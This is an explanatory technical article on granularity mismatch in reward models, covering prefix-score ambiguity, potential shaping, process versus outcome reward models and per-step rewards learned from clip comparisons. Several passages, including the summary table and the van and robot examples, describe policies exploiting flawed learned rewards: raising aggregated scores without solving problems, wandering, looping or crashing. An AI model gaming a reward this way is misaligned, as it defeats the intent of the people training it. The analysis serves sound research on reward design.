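# Granularity mismatch between how reward models are trained and how they are queried

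## What does it mean to train a reward model on one unit and query it on another?

A reward model is a learned function that scores the behaviour of an AI system. Developers use one when it would be too expensive to consult a human judge or check against a known right answer every time. Most reward models learn from judgements of fairly large pieces of behaviour, such as a chatbot's finished answer or a short video clip of a simulated robot. Engineers then often use the same model to score something smaller, down to a single word of a half-written answer. Sometimes they instead score a whole solution with a model that learned from judgements of individual lines. Both are cases of granularity mismatch, in which a reward model is trained on judgements of one unit and then used to score a different unit.

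Reward models are useful mostly because they save human time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Anyone can recognise a scrambled egg, but nobody knows how to write that goal as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A person could score the robot instead, but reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So people judge a small sample, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and the network scores everything else. In the 2017 paper, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

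### The units

The *policy* is the system that developers train or steer, and it chooses what to do next. An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete run of the policy's behaviour, such as a full game of Pong. At each *time step* of the episode, the policy receives an observation and takes an action. A *segment* is a short clip of an episode, usually of fixed length. Christiano and colleagues showed people segments of one to two seconds.

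In a language model, the action is a *token*, a word or fragment of a word, which the model writes one at a time. The *response* is the whole reply to a prompt and corresponds to the episode. A *prefix* is the part of the response written so far. In work on mathematical reasoning, a *step* is a delimited piece of a written solution, such as a line of algebra, so it usually spans many tokens. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on a new line. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes other methods that merge neighbouring steps or place the boundaries according to the model's confidence.

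### From comparisons to a score

Language models are usually tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) describes in three stages. First, a base model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. A reward model then learns from many such choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

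The second stage rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person really made:

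loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.82. If the person chose A, the loss is about 0.20. If the person chose B, the loss is about 1.70, and training pushes the scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same losses. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* points out that only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss.

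In the standard design, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. The network also computes internal states at all the earlier tokens, and the same layer can turn any of those into a number, but the training loss uses only the number from the last token.

Developers put the finished score to work in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy is trained to maximise

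average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ base model),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and the KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the original model. The constant β sets the price of drifting. In best-of-N, the language model stays as it is. It writes N complete responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N with an ordinary reward model involves no mismatch of units, because finished responses are what the reward model learned from.

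Reward-guided decoding also leaves the language model frozen, but the reward model intervenes during the writing. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, describe the common version, in which each candidate for the next token gets the combined score

log π(token | prompt, prefix) + w · r(prompt, prefix + token).

Here π is the frozen model's probability and w is a weight. The system picks the highest-scoring candidate, or samples one according to the scores, and moves on to the next position. When each candidate is one token, almost everything the reward model scores is unfinished text. Candidates can also be chunks or sentences, and if each one is an entire response, the procedure becomes best-of-N.

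### Outcome reward models, process reward models and value functions

Three kinds of evaluator produce numbers that look alike and mean different things.

An outcome reward model learns from labels for complete responses. In mathematics, the label is often just whether the final answer is right. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step given the steps before it. A value function gives the expected final reward if a specified policy continues from a given point.

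The value of a prefix depends on the policy that continues it. If a half-written solution has an arithmetic slip in its third line, a strong policy may notice the slip and recover, so the prefix has a high value under that policy. Under a weak policy, its value is low. A PRM that judges correctness should mark the third line wrong in both cases. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, argues that a reward model's mid-response output should be an expectation of this sort, but concedes that it captures the expected outcome after continuation, not the intrinsic quality of the prefix.

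The literature does not clearly separate process reward models (PRMs) from value functions. Some PRMs learn from human labels of whether each step is correct. Others learn from Monte Carlo labels. To produce one, a language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. A PRM trained on these labels is, in effect, a value function. Liu and colleagues call the human labels "correctness" and the Monte Carlo labels "value", and note that a logically correct step need not make a correct final answer more likely.

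The meaning of "outcome reward model" has also drifted. Lambert traces the idea to a 2021 verifier for grade-school mathematics, which predicted after every token whether the solution would turn out to be correct. Its developers trained it by giving every token the label of the whole solution. Other authors use the term for any model that learns to predict whether a complete response is correct. The two designs are prone to different problems when queried on a prefix.

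### Input, label and aggregation

The most obvious problem is that the input is unfamiliar. A standard reward model is trained to score only complete responses, not prefixes that stop mid-sentence. Rashid and colleagues prove that its training loss does not constrain prefix scores, and in Nikulkov's tests of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 reward models, accuracy was mostly near chance halfway through a response. Verifiers in the 2021 style largely avoid this problem because they were trained on every prefix of each training solution.

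When one judgement covers many decisions, copying it onto each decision adds no information about which of them earned it. If a solution contains nine sound lines and one fatal error, the label "wrong" applies to all ten. If two errors cancel, every line is labelled "right", including the two errors. *SAPO* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, gives an example in which a language model names a catalogue item by writing a short code of several tokens. A code that goes wrong only at its last token and a code that goes wrong at the start both name the wrong item. Ordinary training on outcomes accurately treats both as failures, but it gives them the same credit and spreads it over every token, including the correct ones.

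The remaining problem is aggregation, which arises when a system has scores for many small units and needs one score for the larger unit they form. It can take the sum, mean, minimum or product of the scores, or use only the last one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, reading the product as the probability that every step is correct. Consider a solution of five steps that each score 0.9, and another of two steps that each score 0.8. The short solution has the higher product, 0.64 to 0.59, but the long one has the higher mean, minimum, last score and sum (4.5 to 1.6). A PRM trained to classify steps one at a time was not trained to make any of these comparisons.

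The choice of aggregation rule also involves assumptions about the task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, observe that a sum suits a robot that should stay upright for as long as possible. Summing positive token scores in a summary, however, favours length for its own sake. For short prompts whose effect may depend on one key token, they suggest something closer to a maximum. They trained the token scores using the chosen rule, so that the combined score had to match the preferences. This is the usual way to keep aggregation from causing a mismatch, but it only works if whoever uses the scores later applies the same rule.

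### Coarse to fine, and fine to coarse

A reward model trained on whole outputs and queried on their parts lacks information, because a judgement of the whole may be compatible with many different judgements of the parts. When the model is instead trained on parts and queried on wholes, its judgements of the parts may be good, and the weak point is the rule that adds them up. Some systems involve both kinds of mismatch. Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward for each time step so that the sum over a clip predicted which clip people preferred, then trained the policy to maximise the sum over far longer runs.

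Developers sometimes avoid the mismatch by collecting judgements of the unit that the system will later score, but this can require a lot of human labelling. Lightman and colleagues' dataset needed 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to math problems, whereas a computer can check most final answers in math without human labels. Other units are hard for people to judge. Rashid and colleagues remark that people find it hard to compare partial texts, and most preference datasets contain no such comparisons. In robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that each comparison of longer clips taught the reward model significantly more than a comparison of single frames. People judge best when they see enough to understand what is happening, while training and decoding work token by token or frame by frame, so the mismatch tends to return even when the labelling is carefully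 designed.

The main cases are these.

| Setting | Unit of training | Unit of query | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and games, from comparisons of clips | Segment | Time step, summed over an episode | A constant added to every time step cancels between clips of equal length, but pays the policy for longer or shorter episodes |
| RLHF with a reward for each token | Response | Token or sentence | Credit or blame lands on text that had no part in the judgement |
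| Reward-guided decoding | Response | Prefix | Prefix scores can be arbitrary and steer the text badly |
| Verifier with final-answer labels | Whole solution | Step | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer scores well |
| PRM with Monte Carlo labels | Completed solutions that continue from a step | Correctness of the step | A wrong step scores well if the completing model tends to recover |
| PRM in best-of-N or reinforcement learning | Step | Whole solution, through an aggregation rule | The policy raises the combined score without solving the problem better |

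### The phrase in the literature

"Granularity mismatch" is not a settled technical term. Yang and colleagues used it in 2023 for the gap between preferences, which people give for whole sequences, and language model training, which happens token by token. They were concerned with the labels, because feedback that comes only at the end of a sequence makes learning noisier and less efficient. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the phrase to reward-guided decoding, where a model built to judge complete responses has to score incomplete ones, and cites *GenARM* for the problem.

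Two papers from 2026 are closer to the older sense. *SAPO* uses the term "action-granularity mismatch" for cases where one score for a response becomes the credit for each of its tokens. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* studies models that answer questions about medical images and finds the mismatch in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward there is implicit in the policy's probabilities for the whole response, and the paper criticises the training for rewarding or penalising all the tokens uniformly.

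The difference between the two senses matters in practice because distributing a response's score better across its tokens may help a policy learn, but it doesn't help a decoder whose reward model can't accurately score partial responses.

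## What does a judgement of the whole settle about its parts?

When a person prefers one finished answer to another, the choice is evidence of how their total scores compare. Many ways of dividing those totals among the words would lead to the same choice, and collecting more choices of the same kind does not distinguish between these divisions. Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used later.

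### Why a prefix score can be anything

Theorem 1 of Rashid and colleagues is about a reward model that learns only from comparisons of complete responses, through the Bradley-Terry loss. Such a model may give a prefix any score at all. The argument is short, provided that an end marker distinguishes complete responses from prefixes:

1. Every term in the loss depends only on the scores of two complete responses.
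2. Take a reward model that makes this loss as small as possible. Change its score for one prefix to any number, and leave its scores for complete responses alone.
3. No term in the loss has changed, so the altered model fits the data exactly as well as the original.

The published proof relies on counting equations instead. It treats the score of a text as the sum of the rewards for its tokens. A three-token response with a score of 4 therefore gives one equation with three unknowns. The token rewards could be 1, 1 and 2, or 100, −50 and −46. After the first token, the prefix score is 1 in one case and 100 in the other. Responses with the same opening share some of the unknowns, but their scores still don't determine the token rewards, because the reward for each response's last token can always be adjusted to keep the total the same.

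In the extreme case, all the reward sits on the last token and every prefix scores zero. This is a valid solution to the training problem. But in reward-guided decoding, the base model alone then determines each token until the one that ends the response, and the earlier calls to the reward model use compute without providing any guidance.

The theorem shows what can happen, but a real reward model is more constrained. It uses the same parameters for prefixes and complete texts, so a prefix full of insults may well score low. But this regularity comes from the network's design and earlier training, and the loss doesn't correct it where it is wrong. Nikulkov found near-chance accuracy halfway through a response, which suggests that the regularity is unreliable.

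### Rewards that whole-episode judgements cannot tell apart

Reinforcement learning has an older description of the same freedom. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced *potential-based shaping* in 1999, for agents that move between states and earn a reward for each move. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state and is zero wherever an episode ends. Then replace the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a with

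R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. It can be set to 1 for short episodes. Over a whole episode, the potential of each intermediate state is added once, when the agent arrives, and subtracted once, when it leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(first state).

Suppose a robot must walk down a corridor and through a door to reach a goal, which earns a true reward of 1. The potential is 0 at the start, 5 in the corridor, −2 at the door and 0 at the goal.

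| Move | True reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to corridor | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| Corridor to door | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| Door to goal | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Whole episode | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No judgement of whole episodes can distinguish the two reward columns, because every complete route from the start has the same total under both.

A segment that stops before the end of the episode keeps the potential terms at both ends, so shaping changes its total by γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), where n is the number of moves. For example, if one segment is the robot's first move and another is its last, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people prefer the last move 73% of the time under the true reward, but 12% of the time under the shaped reward. Enough comparisons of this kind would show that the shaped reward is wrong. However, if two segments have the same length, first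 state and last state, shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so comparing them reveals nothing about the potential.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much about the reward each kind of data leaves undetermined. A reward is *partially identifiable* if several reward functions fit the data equally well even with unlimited data. Comparisons of whole episodes determine the reward up to potential shaping in which all the starting states have the same potential. They also don't constrain the reward for transitions that no episode can reach. Exact numerical scores for every episode add only the constraint that the shared starting potential is zero.

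Comparisons of segments determine the reward for every possible move only if the data include segments of all lengths, down to a single move compared with an empty segment. Real datasets often use segments of one fixed length, and adding a constant to the reward for every move then changes none of the comparisons. Skalse and colleagues leave the case of restricted lengths open. They also assume that people make mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The rate at which people choose the worse option then shows how close the two options are, whereas choices without mistakes would show only which is better.

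In text, the state is the prefix, and each prefix can be reached in only one way. Any redistribution of reward among tokens that preserves the totals of complete responses is therefore a case of potential shaping, where Φ of a prefix is the amount by which the redistribution has changed the running total so far. Theorem 1 and potential shaping describe the same freedom to move reward between tokens.

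Shaping never changes which policy is optimal. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless if the goal is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. An optimiser that adds up whole episodes will treat the robot's rewards of 5, −7 and 3 the same as 0, 0 and 1, because both total 1. But anyone who reads the shaped rewards one at a time will conclude that entering the corridor was the best move and walking on to the door was a serious mistake. Reward-guided decoding has this weakness because it commits to each token before later rewards can cancel earlier ones.

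### A prefix has no score until someone finishes it

Training the model to predict the correct score for each prefix would require deciding which score is correct. There are several candidates, and they can disagree about which prefix is better.

Consider a language with two tokens, A and B, in which every response is two tokens long. The rewards are 3 for AA, 0 for AB, 2 for BA and 2 for BB. The base model is equally likely to continue with either token. Is it better to start with A or with B?

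| How the response gets finished | Score of A | Score of B | Better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model continues at random (average) | 1.5 | 2 | B |
| The best ending always follows (maximum) | 3 | 2 | A |
| The ideal RLHF policy continues, with β = 1 (soft value) | 2.36 | 2 | A |

The soft value takes some explaining. RLHF maximises the reward minus β times the drift from the base model. The ideal policy for this objective gives each complete response a probability proportional to

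π(response) · exp(r(response) / β),

where π is the base model's probability. To get the probability of a prefix, add this up over all the ways of completing it. The result is proportional to the base model's probability of the prefix times the average of exp(r / β) over the base model's continuations. A decoder that works token by token will therefore reproduce the ideal policy if it scores each prefix by

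V(prefix) = β · log(average of exp(r / β)).

With β = 1, the score of A is log((e³ + e⁰) / 2), or about 2.36. After writing A, the ideal policy continues to AA about 95% of the time. Its average reward is then 2.86, and subtracting the penalty of 0.50 for drifting gives the score of 2.36.

The soft value lies between the average and the maximum. As β grows, the penalty for drifting increases and the soft value approaches the average; as β shrinks, it approaches the maximum. In this example, the preferred start changes from A to B when β rises above about 2.08. Changing the base model can also change the ranking, even if β and the rewards stay fixed. If the base model followed A with another A three quarters of the time, A's average would rise to 2.25, above B's.

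Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue that a prefix's score should be the maximum reward that any completion of it can earn. They criticise controlled decoding, which trains a prefix scorer to predict the average reward when the base model finishes the text. In their counterexample, one prefix leads with equal probability to a response with reward 6 or one with reward −6, and another always leads to a response with reward 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding favours the second prefix, although the best response begins with the first. They object that a score meant to improve the base model should not depend on which completions that model tends to produce. To obtain the maximum instead, they propose that the score of a prefix should equal the highest score among its one-token extensions.

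The objection is sound if the decoder reliably finds the good ending. If it picks the first prefix to reach the 6 but writes the response worth −6 half the time, it would have done better with the 4. The right score for a prefix therefore depends on the procedure that will write the rest. A real guided decoder is a base model with some steering, so neither the average nor the maximum describes it exactly.

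The same problem affects human judgements of unfinished text. In a small check in their 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two cut-off summaries looked more promising for completion. The answer depends on who each person imagines will complete the summary.

### How much can a system learn from outcomes alone?

A judgement of the whole does not determine the value of each part, but such judgements may still be enough to learn a good policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies an agent that knows which states it visited and which actions it took, but learns only the sum of its rewards at the end of each episode. Each episode gives one equation in the unknown rewards. If an agent takes action X twice and action Y once for a total of 5, and in another episode takes each once for a total of 3, then X must be worth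 2 and Y must be worth 1. When the rewards are noisy, the agent fits the equations by least squares.

Their performance measure is *regret*, the total reward an agent loses over K episodes compared with an optimal policy. For S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their practical algorithm has a regret of at most about S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming SA is at least H. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as 1/√K. This works because the same few states and actions keep recurring in different combinations. Text has no such repetition if each prefix counts as its own state. A language of two words has more than a million different prefixes of 20 words, and the bound grows with the square of that number.

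Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, drop the restriction to small tables of states. They consider a fixed dataset of episodes with only a total reward for each, and fit a reward for every step so that the sums match the totals. They then prove that the fitted reward predicts the average total of a new policy to within about

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(number of candidate reward functions) / number of episodes).

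Learning from outcome labels, which give only the total over all steps, is no harder than learning from step labels, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. This suggests that if training on step labels (process supervision) does better in practice, the likely cause is the algorithms, not a lack of information in the outcome labels.

A fitted reward can match every episode's total and still be wrong about individual steps. For example, it could be 3 too high in the first half of every episode and 3 too low in the second. If many episodes pass through the same state halfway, the data combine many different first halves with many different second halves. The errors can cancel in all these combinations only if every first half that reaches the state has nearly the same error and every second half has the opposite one. Such an error depends only on the state, so it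 amounts to potential shaping, and a new policy that combines the halves differently will still get the right total. The theorem therefore applies only to totals and doesn't help determine the rewards of individual steps.

The result also depends on C, which measures the *coverage* of the data. C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often that state and action appear together in the data. Suppose each episode in the data consists of 20 random choices between two actions, and the new policy always takes the first action. If earlier choices do not affect later states, C is 2. The same ratio for whole episodes is 2²⁰, or about a million. Much of the achievement of Jia and colleagues is to replace the whole-episode ratio with C.

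This advantage disappears for language models. When each token is an action and the state is everything written so far, two different histories never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting coverage of states and actions essentially reduces to coverage of whole episodes. The argument about halves fails too, because each prefix has only one first half. Good coverage is still possible if the new policy stays close to the data. Best-of-N, for example, can make any given response at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, but it doesn't need prefix scores.

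The guarantee extends to preferences, but if total rewards range from 0 to V, the error bound is multiplied by a factor of V · e^(2V). For V = 5, the exponential part alone is about 22,000. The bound grows because people nearly always choose an option that is far better than the other, so their choices carry little information about the size of the gap.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that a learner using a fixed dataset with outcome labels needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² episodes of length H to come within ε of the best achievable total reward. That is a factor of H more than with step labels, and no method can improve on the dependence on H and ε. Doubling the episode length multiplies the data requirement by 16. The hardest case in the paper has only two actions and deterministic transitions, so the requirement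 does not come from a complicated environment.

All of this assumes that the total is a sum. Ren and Xie also examine tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, such as a mathematical solution that one wrong line would ruin. For a task of H steps, a learner may then need on the order of 2^H episodes, even with good coverage, because a failure doesn't show which step went wrong and successes may be too rare to help. This is a worst case, but a language model that already solves a fair share of its problems has many successes to learn from.

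Outcome labels can also be exponentially worse than step labels when the agent collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome labels are usually almost as good if the environment permits good coverage. But they also construct a family of two-step problems with d features in which step labels require about d²/ε² episodes and outcome labels require exponentially many in d. They warn that an exploring agent that fits a reward model first and plans with it afterwards can get stuck and never gather the data that would correct the model. RLHF also fits first and optimises afterwards, but it often uses a fixed set of comparisons, so the warning does not carry over directly.

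Step labels can also be derived from outcomes, as Monte Carlo labels are. Jia and colleagues compare two ways of turning such labels into rewards. The *Q-function* is the expected final reward after taking a given step. The *advantage* is the Q-function minus the value just before the step, which is how much the step raised the expected final reward. They prove that a policy that maximises the sum of the advantages is also optimal for the true reward, while maximising the sum of the Q-functions can produce a worse policy.

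The responses worth 6, −6 and 4 illustrate the difference. Suppose each response has two tokens and the base model is equally likely to choose either opening. The Q-values are 0 and 6 along the response worth 6, and 4 and 4 along the response worth 4. They sum to 6 and 8, so the worse response ranks higher. The value at the start is 2, so the advantages are −2 and 6 for the better response, and 2 and 0 for the other. These sum to 4 and 2, which are the true rewards minus 2. Summing advantages preserves the correct order because the advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with the value function as the potential. Summing Q-values counts the same expected reward again at every step.

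The theorems on outcome labels do not cover an off-the-shelf reward model. They assume the learner fits a separate score for each step and combines the scores by a known rule to match the label. A standard reward model instead learns a single number for the complete response, with no sum over steps. Even a model built as a sum would have guarantees only if it could represent the true step rewards and its data covered the policy in question. Those guarantees would apply to the policy's average total reward, and would not imply that the score after the fortieth token is accurate or that the model can pick the better of two unfinished answers.

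## What goes wrong when preferences between clips become a reward for every time step?

The theory of summed rewards fits robots and video games better than it fits text, because the same situations recur in many episodes. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. The first trained the policy on the current reward model, the second sent people pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour to compare, and the third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

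The reward model scored each time step, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the two clips' summed scores. Robot clips contained 15 to 60 time steps, and Atari clips contained 25. People could call a tie, which counted as half a preference each way, or answer "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. The formula weighted every step equally, but the policy's training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 or 0.995 per step.

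With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. With 5,500 human comparisons, it matched or beat ordinary training on some of the seven Atari games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing.

### A constant that comparisons cannot detect

Suppose the learned reward for every time step rises by a constant c. A clip of k steps gains kc. If both clips have k steps, the gains cancel:

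(S₁ + kc) − (S₂ + kc) = S₁ − S₂,

where S₁ and S₂ are the original totals. Every predicted preference stays the same, so no number of these comparisons can reveal c. An episode of T steps gains Tc, however, and if the policy's behaviour affects T, the constant can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping never does this.

For example, a robot could end its episode after 5 steps by walking through an exit, or wander until a time limit of 50 steps.

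| Reward per step | Total after 5 steps | Total after 50 steps | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2.5 | −25 | Leave at once |
| +0.5 | 2.5 | 25 | Wander until the limit |

The two rewards differ by c = 1, and both predict a 50% preference for every pair of equal-length clips. If the robot's job is to leave, the positive reward makes it wander. If its job is to stay upright, and falling ends the episode, the negative reward makes it fall over as soon as it can. Adding any c above 0.5 to a reward of −0.5 per step reverses the order of the two episodes, because the short one's total reward is 22.5 higher at first and the long one gains 45c more. Discounting by 0.99 per step weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because the constant still adds 4.9c to the short episode and 39.5c to the long one.

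Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. In the simulated robot tasks, where an episode normally ends when the robot falls over, they replaced that ending with a penalty, which the reward model had to learn from comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so that play looked like one continuous episode. They said they did this because endings give away information about the task, but the change also makes the constant harmless, since every policy receives it at every step.

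They also normalised the learned rewards to an average of zero, noting that the comparisons do not determine the rewards' absolute level. In a task where episodes can end at different times, zero would be only one possible choice of average. With that choice, an agent whose best available future was worse than average would gain by ending the episode.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show with real human data how much damage the constant can do. They taught people to direct a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move usually lost a point or two. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons of three-move clips from 50 people. They fitted a reward with the summed formula and computed the best policy for it.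 The full dataset gave a near-optimal policy, but when they left out the pairs in which a clip ended early, the policy scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal.

Knox and colleagues pad clips that end early with steps whose reward is fixed at zero. If the van arrives after one move, the constant adds c to that clip but 3c to a clip in which the van keeps driving, so comparing the two provides evidence about c. This assumes that people treat the time after the ending as worth nothing. Someone who thinks the van could start another delivery may judge differently.

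### Do people judge a clip by the reward inside it?

The summed formula assumes that people compare *partial returns*, the rewards earned within each clip. Christiano and colleagues encouraged this by telling people to choose the clip in which better things happen, to consider only events they saw, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

Knox and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that people more often judge how good the decisions were. They propose *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from its first state. In a task without chance events,

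regret = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(last state)],

where V* is the total reward that an optimal policy would earn from that state onwards. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1). When chance matters, they measure each action by its expected result, so that buying a winning lottery ticket still counts as a bad decision.

Suppose the van loses 1 point with each move. In one clip it drives two squares towards its destination, and in the other it drives two squares away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the summed formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. But the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because each wrong move loses a point and adds a move to the remaining journey, which loses another point. The regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98%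 of the time.

Comparisons based on regret also provide information about the constant. If moves earned points instead of costing them, the van would score highest by never arriving, and different clips would count as good driving. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine the set of optimal policies, even when people make no mistakes.

The regret model fits the human data better than partial return does, though not perfectly. On comparisons held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing. A more flexible model, with separate weights for the value of the first state, the rewards within the clip and the value of the last state, reached 0.55. Relative to a weight of 1 on the rewards, people gave a weight of 0.94 to the value of the last state but only 0.53 to the value of the first. They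 seem to have cared a lot about how promising the last state was and only partly allowed for how promising the first one was.

This comes from one small grid, and the researchers had taught the participants its rewards. Knox and colleagues believe that training and the labelling interface can influence how people judge, so Christiano and colleagues' labellers may have behaved differently. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) add that people may not know what optimal behaviour looks like. They assume instead that people estimate how well the policy they are watching will do after the clip ends.

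### When the learned reward is really an advantage

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that if people judge by regret but the system fits a sum of rewards, it learns the *optimal advantage*. This is how much an action changes the expected total reward compared with acting optimally, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages, so the procedure for fitting rewards also fits advantages. In the example with the van, the learned "reward" is 0 for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away.

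Using the exact advantage as a reward is harmless, because it is the true reward after potential-based shaping. The best action in every state scores 0, so optimal routes total 0 and all others total less. An advantage can even speed up learning, because the immediate reward shows which action is best. In 100 gridworlds, Knox and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with a learned advantage than with the true reward. In earlier robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues also found that 1,400 simulated comparisons gave slightly better results than the true reward. They suggested that their reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success.

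Problems arise when the learned advantage is slightly wrong, for example because of the undetected constant. If every score is 1.1 too high, a move towards the destination scores 1.1 instead of 0, and a move away scores −0.9 instead of −2. Driving back and forth then gains 0.2 per round trip, so a policy that maximises the total never arrives. If every score is instead 5 too low, a five-move drive to the destination totals −25. Driving into a ditch one move away, which ends the episode and has a true advantage of −10, totals −15, so the policy drives into the ditch.

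A policy that picks the action with the highest score in each state would drive correctly in both cases, because the constant shifts every action's score equally. Knox and colleagues prove that this simpler rule leads to the same behaviour as maximising the total if the best score in every state is exactly 0. When it is not, they consider *loops*, routes that return to the state where they began. The optimiser avoids ending the episode if some loop has a positive total, because it can repeat that loop forever, and tries to end the episode if all loops have negative totals.

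Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds. The two ways of using the learned advantage performed differently in only 75 runs, so the mistake was usually harmless in these tasks. The loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75 runs, and in the other two, both were close to optimal. Padding clips that end early moved the best scores closer to 0 but did not remove the error. They warn that an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode remains common.

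They also point out that RLHF for chatbots commonly treats a whole reply as one action and ignores later turns of the conversation. Training then favors the highest-scoring reply, so it makes no difference whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The distinction would matter again if developers added up the scores over conversations that the chatbot could lengthen or cut short.

### Judgements that no sum of steps can fit

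Suppose someone wants a robot vacuum cleaner to clean room A and then room B, rather than clean either room twice. If cleaning a given room always earns the same reward, preferring "A then B" to "A twice" requires r(A) + r(B) > 2r(A), so B must be worth more than A. Preferring it to "B twice" requires A to be worth more than B. No pair of rewards satisfies both conditions, so collecting more comparisons from the person would not help.

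The contradiction disappears if the reward model's input includes which rooms are already clean, because cleaning a room a second time then counts as a different event. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called *Markovian*. The problem arises when the model's input leaves out part of the history that people care about.

Some judgements appear to depend on a whole clip but can still be expressed as a sum of rewards for each step. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, Christiano and colleagues told people that spending some time near the target and some time far from it was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. A reward of minus the squared distance captures this preference. Two steps at distances 0 and 2 total −4, while two steps at distance 1 total −2.

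When the history does matter, the reward model needs some form of memory. Christiano and colleagues' Atari model took the last four frames as input. For tasks that depend on the whole sequence, they suggested a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. Early and colleagues used such a network in 2022, and Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer (2023) can also learn rewards that depend on history.

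Giving a reward model memory helps only if the comparisons it is trained on include the relevant history. A model cannot learn from two-second clips that opening a door is good only if the robot picked up a parcel a minute earlier, especially if labelers are told to ignore what happened before the clip. A reward model whose scores depend on context also needs similar context when it scores the policy's behavior, or there will be a new mismatch between training and use.

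### Training the policy on whole clips

Two methods from 2026 avoid giving the policy a separate reward for each time step. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, still learn a score for each step, but they use only the sum over a clip. The method works with a fixed set of recorded behaviour:

1. Fit the step scores so that their sums predict which clips people prefer.
2. Give each recorded clip the weight exp(sum / λ), where λ controls how strongly the best clips dominate.
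3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with every action in a clip receiving that clip's weight.

With λ = 1, a clip whose scores sum to 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a clip whose scores sum to 0. Every action in the higher-scoring clip gets this weight, including any bad ones.

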